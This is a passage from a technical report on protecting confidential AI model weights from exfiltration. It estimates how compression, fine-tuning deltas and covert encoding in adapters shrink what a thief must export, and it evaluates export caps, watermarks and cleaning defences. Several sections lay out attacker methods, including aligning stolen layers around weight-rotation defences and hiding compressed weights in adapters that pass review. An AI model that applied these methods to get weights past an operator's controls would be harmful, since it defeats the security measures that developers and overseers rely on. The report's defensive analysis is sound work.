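| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
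| | random weights | 25.6 | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, 50 million tokens | 16 (original, not retrained) | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 |
| | random weights | 27.4 | 6.0 |

The random-weights rows show that the models learned almost none of the knowledge MMLU tests from the retraining, so that knowledge came from the compressed file. Qwen2-1.5B kept about three quarters of its margin over guessing at 0.58 bits per weight, which makes the file 28 times smaller than the original. AQLM, a leading method for running models in compressed form, scored no better than chance at that size or at 1.15 bits. The advantage disappears with more bits, and AQLM did just as well for Qwen2-7B at 3 bits.

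MMLU makes the copies look better than they are. At 1.15 bits the score fell by only 1.6 points, but the loss on web text rose by 0.41, so the model gave the correct next word-piece about a third less probability on average. Brown and colleagues did not test long tasks, where errors can build up. The comparison also lacks a version of the original model that had the same retraining, which might have scored a little higher than 56.5.

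Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models survive compression better, because the error in the compressed weights was smaller for larger models in the Pythia family. The table seems to show the opposite, but Qwen2-7B received a twentieth of the retraining given to a model one fifth its size.

### The 0.1-bit figure

The paper's most alarming estimate is that Llama-3-70B might compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. This estimate is based only on weight error, because Brown and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run the compressed model.

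There are two reasons to doubt it. First, the error is a plain average of squared differences, so it is small whenever the weights are small, and wider models usually have smaller weights. Second, information theory limits how accurate a copy with 0.1 bits per weight can be. If the weights were independent and normally distributed, any copy with R bits per weight would lose at least a fraction 2^(−2R) of their energy (the sum of their squares), which is 87% at 0.1 bits. Real weights have some structure, so the loss could be smaller, but the spectra above suggest that much of a trained matrix looks like noise.

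The same formula gives a weight error of 20% at 1.15 bits and 45% at 0.58 bits, where Qwen2-1.5B still worked fairly well after retraining. So weight error alone doesn't show whether a copy works. An operator should plan for about half a bit per weight, the lowest level at which anyone has shown that a language model's knowledge survives, and treat 0.1 bits as unproven.

### What retraining costs

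Alibaba trained Qwen2 on about 7 trillion tokens, so the 1 billion tokens used for repair were about one part in 7,000. For a model of fixed size, computing cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. At that ratio, repairing a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $14,000. Even if a larger model needed a hundred times as much repair, the thief would pay about 1.4% of the original training cost.

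The proportion may not hold for the strongest models of 2026, which go through long reinforcement learning runs after their initial training. Brown and colleagues repaired general knowledge with public text, but nobody knows whether it would also restore skills learned from a company's private training tasks. The BERT result suggests that such late-learned skills could be the most fragile part of the copy. A thief might then get a good general model that lacks the developer's latest advances, which would still be a serious loss for the developer.

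### What this does to an export cap

In the earlier example, stealing a trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes under a cap of 2 gigabytes per day would take a thousand days. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, the model is 144 gigabytes and would take 72 days. At 0.58 bits it is 73 gigabytes and would take 36 days. A single rank-128 adapter for the same model is nearly as large, at about 64 gigabytes. To make stealing the 0.58-bit copy take a thousand days, the operator would have to cut the cap to about 73 megabytes per day, and transferring a single rank-16 adapter would then take 110 days.

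Brown and colleagues make a similar calculation for a hacked server that answers the public's questions. The thief hides stolen data in the answers to fake accounts, and the time needed is

T = M·c / (E·N·s)

Here M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the data sent to each user per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The estimate assumes 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth. With text answers only, the theft takes 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. If each user also receives one image per day, compression cuts the time from 118 days to under four.

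The 32-fold compression corresponds to half a bit per weight, slightly below the lowest level in the table. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation also assumes the chance of detection doesn't rise with the thief's activity. Neither point changes the conclusion much, since 14-fold compression would still cut the time needed for text-only theft to little more than a year.

### Missing layers

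Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector that passes through the whole model. A copy with one layer missing therefore still runs, though badly, and a thief can insert a new layer and train it while keeping the others fixed. How many layers a thief could replace this way is an open question. If all of them are missing, the thief is training from random weights, and in that case a billion tokens of training barely improved the model's MMLU score.

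The closest experiment concerns stolen layers that do not fit together. In 2023, Shlegeris had proposed that a server regularly change its weights without changing the model's behaviour. For example, attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, W_QᵀW_K, so the server can multiply one by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the other. Fragments stolen on different days would then not match.

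Brown and colleagues found a way around this defence. The product stays the same, so the thief can use its SVD as a fixed reference for aligning every fragment. They took one aligned layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B, put it into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained only the matrices that connected the two. The layer worked and the MMLU score recovered within tens of training steps. Aligning all the model's layers at once and relearning the connections together was much harder.

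This is evidence that a thief can fit stolen layers into another model one at a time, with little compute. The connecting matrices hold far less information than a layer, so the result doesn't show that a thief can recreate a layer that never leaked. Still, an operator should not rely on withholding a few layers for protection.

It might be better to withhold the tables that turn words into vectors and back. Andriianov and colleagues left them uncompressed because even mild rank reduction sharply lowered quality. However, the 2024 attack on production models recovered the table that turns vectors back into words, up to a change of basis, from ordinary outputs.

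### Defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tried to make a model harder to compress by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 million tokens with a penalty on correlations between the rows of each weight matrix, which codebook compression exploits. This made compression only 3% to 10% harder, and the results were noisy. In the example above, it would add at most about four days to a 36-day theft.

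Adding noise to the shifting weights increased the attacker's alignment error by nearly 50% and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, but Brown and colleagues expect that a skilled attacker could filter out the noise.

They favour watermarks, which help to trace theft but do not prevent it. Their watermark is a 128-bit message recording when and where the operator loaded a layer. The software expands the message with an error-correcting code and spreads it over many randomly chosen weights as tiny changes, adjusted so that, to a first approximation, they do not affect the loss. Marking a layer takes a tenth of a second on one graphics processor. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the coded bits were wrong and the full message was still readable.

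That test was much gentler than a real theft. In the compression experiments, the thief rounded the weights to around one bit each, then retrained on 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as in that test. Brown and colleagues report no test of whether the watermark survives such compression, and they did not test deliberate removal. The watermark may also tolerate few errors, since a code of this size can correct only about seven wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%.

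Only someone who has the stolen weights can read a watermark, so watermarking does nothing against a thief who keeps the model private. If each research project in an enclave had its own watermark, the operator could identify which project a copy came from when it surfaced.

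## Confidential models that are fine-tuned from public ones

The size estimates so far are for a thief who starts with nothing. But some closed products began as open-weight models that anyone can download. A thief who wants such a product needs only its weight delta, the difference between its weights and the public ones.

### Cursor's Composer 2

The best-documented case is Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026 without mentioning a base model. Users then spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's vice president of developer education, Lee Robinson, confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 and said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final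 model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of the pretraining only.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as the base model and describes what Cursor added. Cursor first did *continued pretraining*, which is more training of the kind that produced the base, here mostly on code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 73.0 according to Moonshot and 65.1 in Cursor's testing. Somebody who stole the delta would gain Composer 2's improvement over Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download.

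*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, again starting from Kimi K2.5's open weights. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other closed products are built on public models.

### How far training moves the weights

Some developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, so outsiders can measure how much each stage changed the weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) does this for three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It divides the length of each delta (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the length of all the weights. It also compares the delta's effect on the model's predictions with that of a random change of the same length.

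| Training stage | Length of delta ÷ length of weights | Effect ÷ effect of a random change |
|---|---|---|
| A stretch of pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.0001–0.001 | 378–22,570 |

A short delta does not necessarily make a small file, because storing numbers to within 10% of their values takes about as many bits whether the numbers are large or small. The last column matters more, because compression errors behave roughly like random changes. In reinforcement learning and DPO, a random error as long as the delta would have hundreds or thousands of times less effect than the delta, so a crude copy could be enough for a thief.

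Shiromani gives a formula for one crude copy, which keeps a random share p of the changes and multiplies them by 1/p. The error's effect, relative to that of the delta, is about

(1 − p) / (p·s)

where s compares the delta with a version whose signs (plus or minus) are random. On average s is about 1,700 for DPO, 620 for reinforcement learning and 3 for supervised fine-tuning. Keeping a tenth of the changes would therefore cause an error of about 0.5% for DPO and 1.5% for reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning the error would be nearly three times as large as the effect worth copying. The formula agreed with measurements to within a factor of about two wherever this kind of thinning worked at all.

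### Compressing the delta of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a more careful method. *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, computes the SVD of the difference and keeps the r largest components. It splits these into the LoRA matrices B and A as PiSSA does, so the result is an ordinary LoRA file. The method needs both sets of weights but no training data.

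They tested it on three of Amazon's Nova models and up to five tasks. At rank 32, the main score was never more than 1.5 points below that of the fully fine-tuned model, and it was often higher. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rank 32 stores 1/64 as many numbers as the full delta, and the compressed delta held only 35% to 44% of the full delta's energy. Rank 512 stores a quarter as many numbers and held 68% to 78%.

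The damage was greater on stricter measures. On a test of questions about financial tables, Nova Pro's answers matched the reference exactly 62% of the time after full fine-tuning, 55% at rank 32, 58% at rank 64 and 61% at rank 512. The tasks were also fairly easy to learn. The prompts did not specify an answer format, so the models scored close to zero on some tasks before fine-tuning, and part of what they learned was how to format the answer.

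Models with more fine-tuning are harder to compress. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, using between 100,000 and 14 million examples. The average change per weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and the existing compression methods lost more and more accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested extensively trained models, with every method but one limited to an eighth of the original size:

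| Method | Size | Average loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated SVD | 1/8 | 36% |
| BitDelta (one bit per weight) | 1/16 | 56% |
| Delta-CoMe (SVD with fewer bits for smaller pieces) | 1/8 | 14% |
| D-QRELO (one bit per weight, then SVD) | 1/8 | 6% |

D-QRELO first stores only the sign of each change and one average size for the whole matrix. It then applies a truncated SVD to the remainder. For example, the training step with weight decay in the section on loss functions gave a delta with the rows (−0.12, −0.21) and (−0.11, −0.22), which has rank two. All the signs are negative and the average size is 0.165, so the one-bit copy has −0.165 in every entry. The remainder has the rows (0.045, −0.045) and (0.055, −0.055). It has rank one, so adding one piece of its SVD to the one-bit copy restores the delta exactly. In real matrices the remainder has many pieces, and at this file size D-QRELO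 keeps the largest 128 for a matrix 4,096 wide.

Plain SVD at the same file size keeps 256 pieces and still loses 36% of the score, whereas 32 pieces were nearly enough for the Nova models. The number of pieces a thief needs (the rank) therefore depends heavily on how much fine-tuning the company did, so an operator cannot rely on a figure from somebody else's experiment.

### Exact copies of the difference

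A thief may also want the exact weights. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan et al., 2025) compares the base and fine-tuned models bit by bit, writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 1001 give 0010. The sign and leading digits of a weight rarely change between related models, so the result is mostly zeros and an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

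On 1,742 public models from Hugging Face, this method combined with removing duplicate files saved 49.5% of the storage. Compressing each model by itself and removing duplicates saved 34.6%, so some of the saving is possible without a base model. An exact delta for a typical fine-tuned model is thus about half as large as the model.

### Why full fine-tuning is harder to compress than LoRA

A merged LoRA model is an exception to these ratios. If a company trained a rank-16 adapter and added it to a public base, the delta has rank 16. Someone with the merged weights can subtract the public ones to recover the adapter's product BA, apart from rounding errors, and store it at rank 16 without losing accuracy.

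Full fine-tuning changes the weights differently from LoRA, even when both reach the same accuracy. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training. LoRA added *intruder dimensions*, directions with large singular values that resemble none of the original directions. In Llama 2-7B, adapters of rank 256 and below had them, but an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics did not. Full fine-tuning produced almost none and instead slightly adjusted the existing directions.

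These adjustments add up to a delta that spreads over many directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the *effective rank*, an estimate of how many directions a matrix spreads over, for RoBERTa, a small model whose matrices are 768 wide. Deltas from full fine-tuning consistently had an effective rank above 400. The effective rank of a LoRA delta cannot exceed the rank of its adapter, and how close it comes to that limit depends on the scaling factor γ. With adapters of rank 768, the effective rank was always above 100 when γ was 2, but consistently below 50 when γ was about 0.01.

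This explains why rank 32 captured less than half of the energy in the Nova deltas. For short fine-tuning runs, the largest few dozen directions held most of the useful change, so a thief does not necessarily need 400. The spread mainly protects models with extensive fine-tuning, like those Li and colleagues tested.

The delta's rank also affects the gradient attack described earlier. An attacker who knows an activation a and the product W'a can subtract the public model's Wa to get the delta times a. If the delta has rank 32, about 32 inputs and their errors determine it, by the same formula that rebuilt a gradient from its two compressed views, compared with the 4,096 inputs needed for a secret matrix of width 4,096 with no public version to subtract. Nobody appears to have tried this on a fine-tuned model, and precision would be a serious obstacle. The common 16-bit format rounds activations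 by up to 0.4%, which can be more than a small delta changes them, so the attacker would have to average over many more inputs.

### Reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, many stored weights are identical to those of the base. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models with their starting points, both in the common 16-bit format:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
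|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, over 3,000 steps on mixed tasks | 36.3–38.4% |

Rounding hides most of the changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for the updates to survive rounding, few weights stayed unchanged.

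A simple format for storing the changes exactly uses one bit per weight to mark whether it changed, followed by the new 16-bit value of each changed weight. For the models in the table trained with reinforcement learning, the file would be between 15% and 70% as large as the model. These figures are upper limits, since the new values are close to the old ones and would compress further. Zhu and colleagues also found that separate runs from the same base tend to change the same weights, so a thief with the base could partly predict which weights changed.

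Compression ratios are much higher in training systems, where the trainer must keep sending new weights to the machines that run the model. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that one update changed only about 0.6% of the 16-bit weights in a 30-billion-parameter model. Sending only the changes was lossless and made each transfer 60 to 101 times smaller for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. Cursor uses a similar system for Composer 2 and reports that each step's difference compresses to "a handful of gigabytes".

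Those ratios apply to one step, not to a whole run. A hundred such files together are as large as the model. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two models for up to 960 steps and found that most of the weights' movement happened in the first 200 to 400, while the set of changed weights kept growing. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that the share of changed weights rises as training continues. Cursor's files would be of little use by themselves anyway, because the first one describes a change to the model as it stood after continued pretraining, and Cursor has not released that model.

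In Hu and colleagues' measurements, a single update changed over 99% of the weights in the trainer's 32-bit working copy. An operator who releases 32-bit weights therefore also reveals many small changes that the 16-bit version does not contain.

### Continued pretraining

Deltas from long continued pretraining should be the hardest to compress, though apparently nobody has published a compression ratio for them. The closest measurement is Shiromani's, for stretches of ordinary pretraining that changed the weights by more than a third of their norm. Those deltas had no more effect than random changes of the same norm, so compression errors would have as much effect for their size as the deltas themselves, and crude copies would fail.

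An exact copy would take a delta of roughly 54% to 66% of the model's nominal size. Xu estimates that a 16-bit weight holds 10 to 12 bits of information. The delta's entries are 0.37 times as large as the weights, so at the same precision each takes log₂(1/0.37) = 1.4 fewer bits, or 8.6 to 10.6 bits. The same calculation for supervised fine-tuning gives 46% to 58%, which fits the half that Wang and colleagues measured.

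Training stages after continued pretraining add little to the delta. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) trained a model first on Tibetan text and then on example answers. The average norm of the change per weight matrix was 2.33 for both stages together, but only 0.36 for the second. A company that does a lot of continued pretraining, as Cursor did, thus gets nearly the same protection as one that trained from scratch. It loses much of that protection if the checkpoint saved after continued pretraining leaks, because the remaining delta is small.

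### A 70-billion-parameter example

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. The table assumes that all its matrices are 8,192 by 8,192, so a rank-r copy has r/4,096 as many numbers as the model. The last column assumes that the operator allows 140 megabytes out per day, so that stealing the full model would take a thousand days.

| File | Size | Days under the cap |
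|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 140 GB | 1,000 |
| Exact delta, typical fine-tuned model | about 70 GB | 500 |
| Exact delta, reinforcement learning with 80% of weights unchanged | 37 GB | 264 |
| D-QRELO delta, extensive fine-tuning | 17.5 GB | 125 |
| Whole model at 0.58 bits per weight, before retraining | 5.1 GB | 36 |
| Ordinary rank-128 adapter | 4.4 GB | 31 |
| Rank-32 delta, light fine-tuning | 1.1 GB | 8 |
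| Ordinary rank-16 adapter | 0.55 GB | 4 |

For a lightly fine-tuned product, the cap delays theft by eight days instead of the intended thousand. The thief also gets a model that works immediately, whereas the heavily compressed copy of the whole model needs retraining, which might not restore its specialized skills.

For an extensively fine-tuned product, the D-QRELO delta is larger than the compressed copy of the whole model. Having the public base still lets the thief skip the retraining and keep about 94% of the fine-tuned scores. Nobody seems to have tried the codebook compression of Brown and colleagues on a delta, so a smaller delta than D-QRELO's may be possible.

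Lowering the cap does not solve the problem for the lightly fine-tuned product. To make the rank-32 delta take a thousand days to extract, the operator would have to set the cap at about 1.1 megabytes per day, and a researcher would then wait 500 days for a rank-16 adapter. Limiting adapter rank fails too, since a limit of rank 128 allows a file large enough to hold the rank-32 delta four times over. The stolen delta and a legitimate rank-32 adapter have the same size, shape and file format, so the operator would have to control how researchers produce the file.

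### Finding the public starting point

A thief can use these methods only after identifying the right base. Subtracting the wrong one gives a delta about as large as the model itself. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, which has nearly the same architecture, and found large differences with little structure.

But few public models will match a given product. The number of layers and the widths of the matrices rule out most of them, and an ordinary adapter file reveals the widths. Someone who can read the secret weights can then test the remaining candidates. Wang and colleagues count how many bits differ, on average, between matching weights of two models. With a threshold of 4 bits out of 16, this method correctly determined whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time, usually with fewer than five comparisons. It is weakest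 for closely related models such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which differ by about 4 bits. A thief could settle such cases by compressing the difference between the secret weights and each candidate's weights, then choosing the candidate that gives the smallest file.

Outsiders without the weights have other clues to which public model a confidential one came from. In the Composer case, a developer reportedly found the Kimi model's name in the requests that Cursor's software sent to its servers. Adapters might also reveal the base. Kawamoto and colleagues matched adapters to their base models by comparing them with reference adapters, which anyone can train on a public model. They did not test bases that had themselves been fine-tuned, but the method might still work because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little.

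Keeping the base secret therefore adds little protection unless the company started from a checkpoint that it never released. An operator who knows the base can subtract it from the product, compress the difference with several of these methods, and test the resulting models on the tasks that make the product valuable. The size of the smallest compressed difference that still gives good performance is a better reference for an export limit than the size of the whole model.

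## Hiding data in the parameters of a trained model

*Covert encoding* means storing unrelated data in the parameters of a model that still does its declared task. A reviewer would refuse a file that openly held a compressed copy of the secret weights, but a dishonest researcher could hide the copy in a file the reviewer expects to approve, such as an adapter that does what the project promised.

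### Why a trained model has spare room

A task usually determines far fewer parameters than the model has. In the running example, W is one of infinitely many matrices that turn (1, 2) into (4, 5). Someone who can choose freely among them can encode a message in the choice.

Real tasks constrain a model far more than this, but adapters also have many more parameters. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning conveys about one bit per attempt. At that rate, the 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, conveyed only 0.7 megabytes of information. A rank-16 adapter for a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, takes up 35 megabytes.

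Files also tend to store numbers more precisely than the task needs. Changing the top-left weight of W from 2 to 2.0001 changes the first output from 4 to 4.0001, which would not affect any test of a model's abilities.

### Memorisation, watermarks and backdoors

*Memorisation* happens unintentionally in ordinary training. *SoK* (2023), a review of the subject, contrasts it with learning general patterns but notes that models appear to need both. Memorised data always come from the training set, whereas a researcher can covertly encode any data their code can read, including another model's weights.

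A *watermark* is also a message in the parameters, but it is meant to identify the owner or source, and it can be tiny. Brown and colleagues proposed one that holds 128 bits, whereas a compressed copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 2 billion bits.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers, such as ignoring safety rules whenever a certain phrase appears. A backdoor does harm when somebody runs the model, whereas covertly encoded data can do harm once the file has left the enclave, even if nobody runs it.

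### Where the data can sit

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) first described the problem, using the example of a company that supplies training code to someone with private data. The code runs in isolation and cannot contact the company, but the data's owner later publishes the trained model, and the company reads the private data out of its parameters. An enclave poses the same problem, with secret weights in place of private data.

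Data can be hidden in the *low-order bits* of a model's parameters, the last binary digits of each one. Song and colleagues found that small image and text classifiers with 32-bit parameters could hold other data in 18 to 22 of those bits while losing at most 0.17 percentage points of accuracy. A text classifier with 2.6 million parameters held 57 million bits of hidden data, enough for 70% of its training set in compressed form.

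Training code can also push the *parameter values*, or only their signs, towards a pattern that represents the data, though this stores less. An image classifier with 460,000 parameters stored rough copies of 455 small greyscale images in its values, or 56 in its signs. Storing cleaner copies tended to reduce accuracy more, by up to 2.6 points on a face-recognition task.

The data can also be stored in a model's *learned behaviour*, so that it returns them as answers to particular inputs. The recipient then needs only permission to query the model, not a copy of its file. The capacity is small, but 17 recognisable faces were recovered from a classifier that could answer only "male" or "female". Keeping an adapter inside the enclave therefore doesn't prevent this kind of leak, although the researcher has to extract the data through the model's answers, which count towards any cap on exports.

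*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) showed that a network's parameters can also be used by a second network that only someone with a secret key can run. When ten networks shared one set of parameters, each lost on average 1.5 points of accuracy on an image test with ten categories and 2.9 points on one with a hundred.

Guo and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a model contains such a network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This concerns the worst case, and some hidden networks may still be easy to find. However, a search would also raise false alarms. When they rearranged the parameters of an innocent network trained on the hundred-category test, it reached 90.6% accuracy on the ten-category one, compared with 93.4% for a network trained for that purpose. An operator can more reliably limit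 how much hidden data a file can hold than prove that it holds none.

### How much an adapter can hold

An adapter usually stores 16 bits per parameter, but it would no longer work if all of them were replaced with other data. A better measure of how much data it can hide is the number of bits that can change without loss of accuracy. Song and colleagues overwrote the lower 18 to 22 bits of each 32-bit parameter. Converting to the common 16-bit format removes the lower 16 bits, so only 2 to 6 of the overwritten bits would be left. Their classifiers were small and of older designs, so the figure for a language-model adapter may differ.

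Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much data adapters can store through training. They used random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options and so carried 11 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, someone who has the model needs only one more bit to identify it, so the adapter has stored the other 10.

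On a model with 2.2 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.4 bits per parameter, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored 2.0 to 2.5. These figures are lower bounds because they were still rising when training stopped. They are consistent with the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines had taken from earlier work. On the 2.2-million-parameter model, adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on the attention matrices.

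Planting data in a model seems harder through ordinary reinforcement learning than through supervised training. Tan and colleagues mixed random two-digit codes into the training examples for one adapter. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the planted information and reinforcement learning stored none, because the model has to produce a code by chance before a reward can reinforce it. An operator who allows only reinforcement learning with simple rewards therefore makes it harder to hide data through training, but this does not stop a researcher whose code can write to the adapter file directly.

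### Seven adapters for one small model

We can estimate how many adapters it would take to leak a whole model by using the dimensions of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. In each of its 28 layers, the input and output widths of the seven weight matrices add up to 38,912. A rank-16 adapter on all these matrices has 16 × 38,912 × 28 = 17.4 million parameters, or 35 megabytes at 16 bits each.

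The copy has to be small but still usable. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a level at which a similar model kept most of its knowledge after retraining, the base takes up about 244 megabytes. The number of adapters needed depends on how much of each file is payload:

| Payload per adapter parameter | Payload per file | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (every bit) | 35 MB | 7 |
| 4 bits (a quarter) | 8.7 MB | 28 |
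| 3.4 bits (best adapter of Tan and colleagues) | 7.4 MB | 33 |
| 2 bits (their lowest figure for Qwen2.5) | 4.4 MB | 56 |

These figures are calculated, not measured in a demonstrated theft. The top row is an upper limit that no working adapter could reach, and the lower rows assume that the adapter needs almost none of its capacity for anything else. Still, 28 files would not stand out in a research project, since the studies described earlier that classified adapters by their training data or their base model used 36 and 168 adapters.

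For larger models, suppose that all matrices are d × d, that the copy uses R bits per parameter, and that a share f of each rank-r adapter is payload. A matrix then needs Rd² bits and its adapter offers 16 × 2rd × f, so the number of files is

N = Rd / (32rf)

With d = 8,192, as in the trillion-parameter example, R = 1.15 and r = 16, this gives 18 files if every bit is payload and 74 if a quarter of the bits are. At rank 128, it gives between two and three files in the first case and about nine in the second. The number of files grows with the model's width and falls as the adapter's rank rises, so a rank limit that protects a large model may be too loose for a small one. As with gradients, the relevant quantity is the total taken out by everyone working on the same base model.

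The calculation also assumes that the researcher's code can read the secret weights and write the adapter file, since covert encoding can only take out of the enclave data that the code can already read. With an output-only interface like Tinker's, the server writes the file, and the customer supplies only text and one number per token. The customer can make the adapter memorise that text, but this leaks nothing because the customer already has it.

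### Medical platforms that release models but not images

Hospitals and health agencies have faced a similar problem for longer than AI companies have. Many let researchers train models on patient records or scans inside a controlled environment, and some of these platforms let them export the trained model but not the images. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) call the review of outputs an *airlock* and note that nobody can withdraw a model's weights after sharing them.

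Rules for releasing trained models vary widely. UK LLC, a British research environment for long-term health studies, does not allow AI models in or out, under a policy last revised in May 2026. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* treats the release of some trained models as equivalent to giving direct access to participants' data, and prohibits it. Findata, the Finnish health data authority, asks applicants to complete a questionnaire about how they built the model and will use it. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes 28 rules, which include attacking a model before release and sorting projects by risk.

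Platforms that test models mostly look for accidental memorisation. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from a health data service in Dundee, describes *membership inference*, an attack that tries to tell from a model's answers whether a given patient's record was in the training data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, software that simulates such attacks. These tests can catch a careless researcher, but they are not designed to find data that somebody has deliberately hidden in the parameters.

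After sellers offered UK Biobank's health data on a Chinese website, UK Biobank also introduced a strict limit on the size of exported files and suspended access to its research platform while it did so, Digital Health reported in *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. It planned daily monitoring of exports and an automated checking system for around the end of 2026.

Size limits protect confidential weights better than they protect medical data. Leaking a single recognisable scan, which is a small file, breaches a patient's privacy. Even a small working model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so an operator can allow a few small adapters and still keep their total size well below what a thief would need to copy the model.

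### Cleaning an adapter before release

An operator can alter a model slightly before releasing it, hoping to damage hidden data more than useful skills. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several such alterations on medical image classifiers that had secretly learned to reproduce their training images. In the table, a classifier's score is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect ranking. The image score measures how closely the recovered images match the originals, and is 100 when they are identical.

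| Cleaning step | Skin images: classifier | Skin images: recovered images | Chest X-rays: classifier | Chest X-rays: recovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 95.6 | 49.7 | 71.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuning with steps 100 times larger | 85.9 | 13.6 | 50.0 | 30.5 |
| Noise, then fine-tuning | 87.1 | 39.0 | 59.6 | 53.2 |
| Pruning small weights, then fine-tuning | 87.0 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 49.5 |
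| Fine-tuning with larger steps in early layers | 87.8 | 11.5 | 66.2 | 13.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left much of the hidden content in place. Thellier and colleagues' method, in the last row, did best and reduced accuracy only slightly on the skin images. It took 27% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. A plain performance test is also worth running first, since the classifier that hid the images in the X-ray columns was no better than guessing at its declared task.

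Every cleaning method ruined data hidden in the low-order bits. But the method in the last row then failed to restore the accuracy of the chest X-ray classifier, so an operator has to test each cleaned model again. Thellier, Li and colleagues later reported in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* (September 2026) that hidden medical scans stayed recognisable after common cleaning steps.

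Compressed weights hidden in a model's parameters might not survive as well as hidden images do. A scan with a few errors is still recognizable, but one wrong entry in a codebook file replaces a whole group of weights with unrelated ones. Nobody appears to have tested this, so an operator shouldn't rely on it.

Rounding and noise have an advantage over fine-tuning, because they limit capacity whatever the method of hiding. Rounding the 17.4 million parameters of the example adapter to 4 bits each shrinks the file to 8.7 megabytes, so a thief would need at least 28 files even if every remaining bit were payload. For noise, the limit comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the parameters have a typical size s and the operator adds independent random noise of typical size n, each parameter can carry at most

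½ log₂(1 + s²/n²) bits

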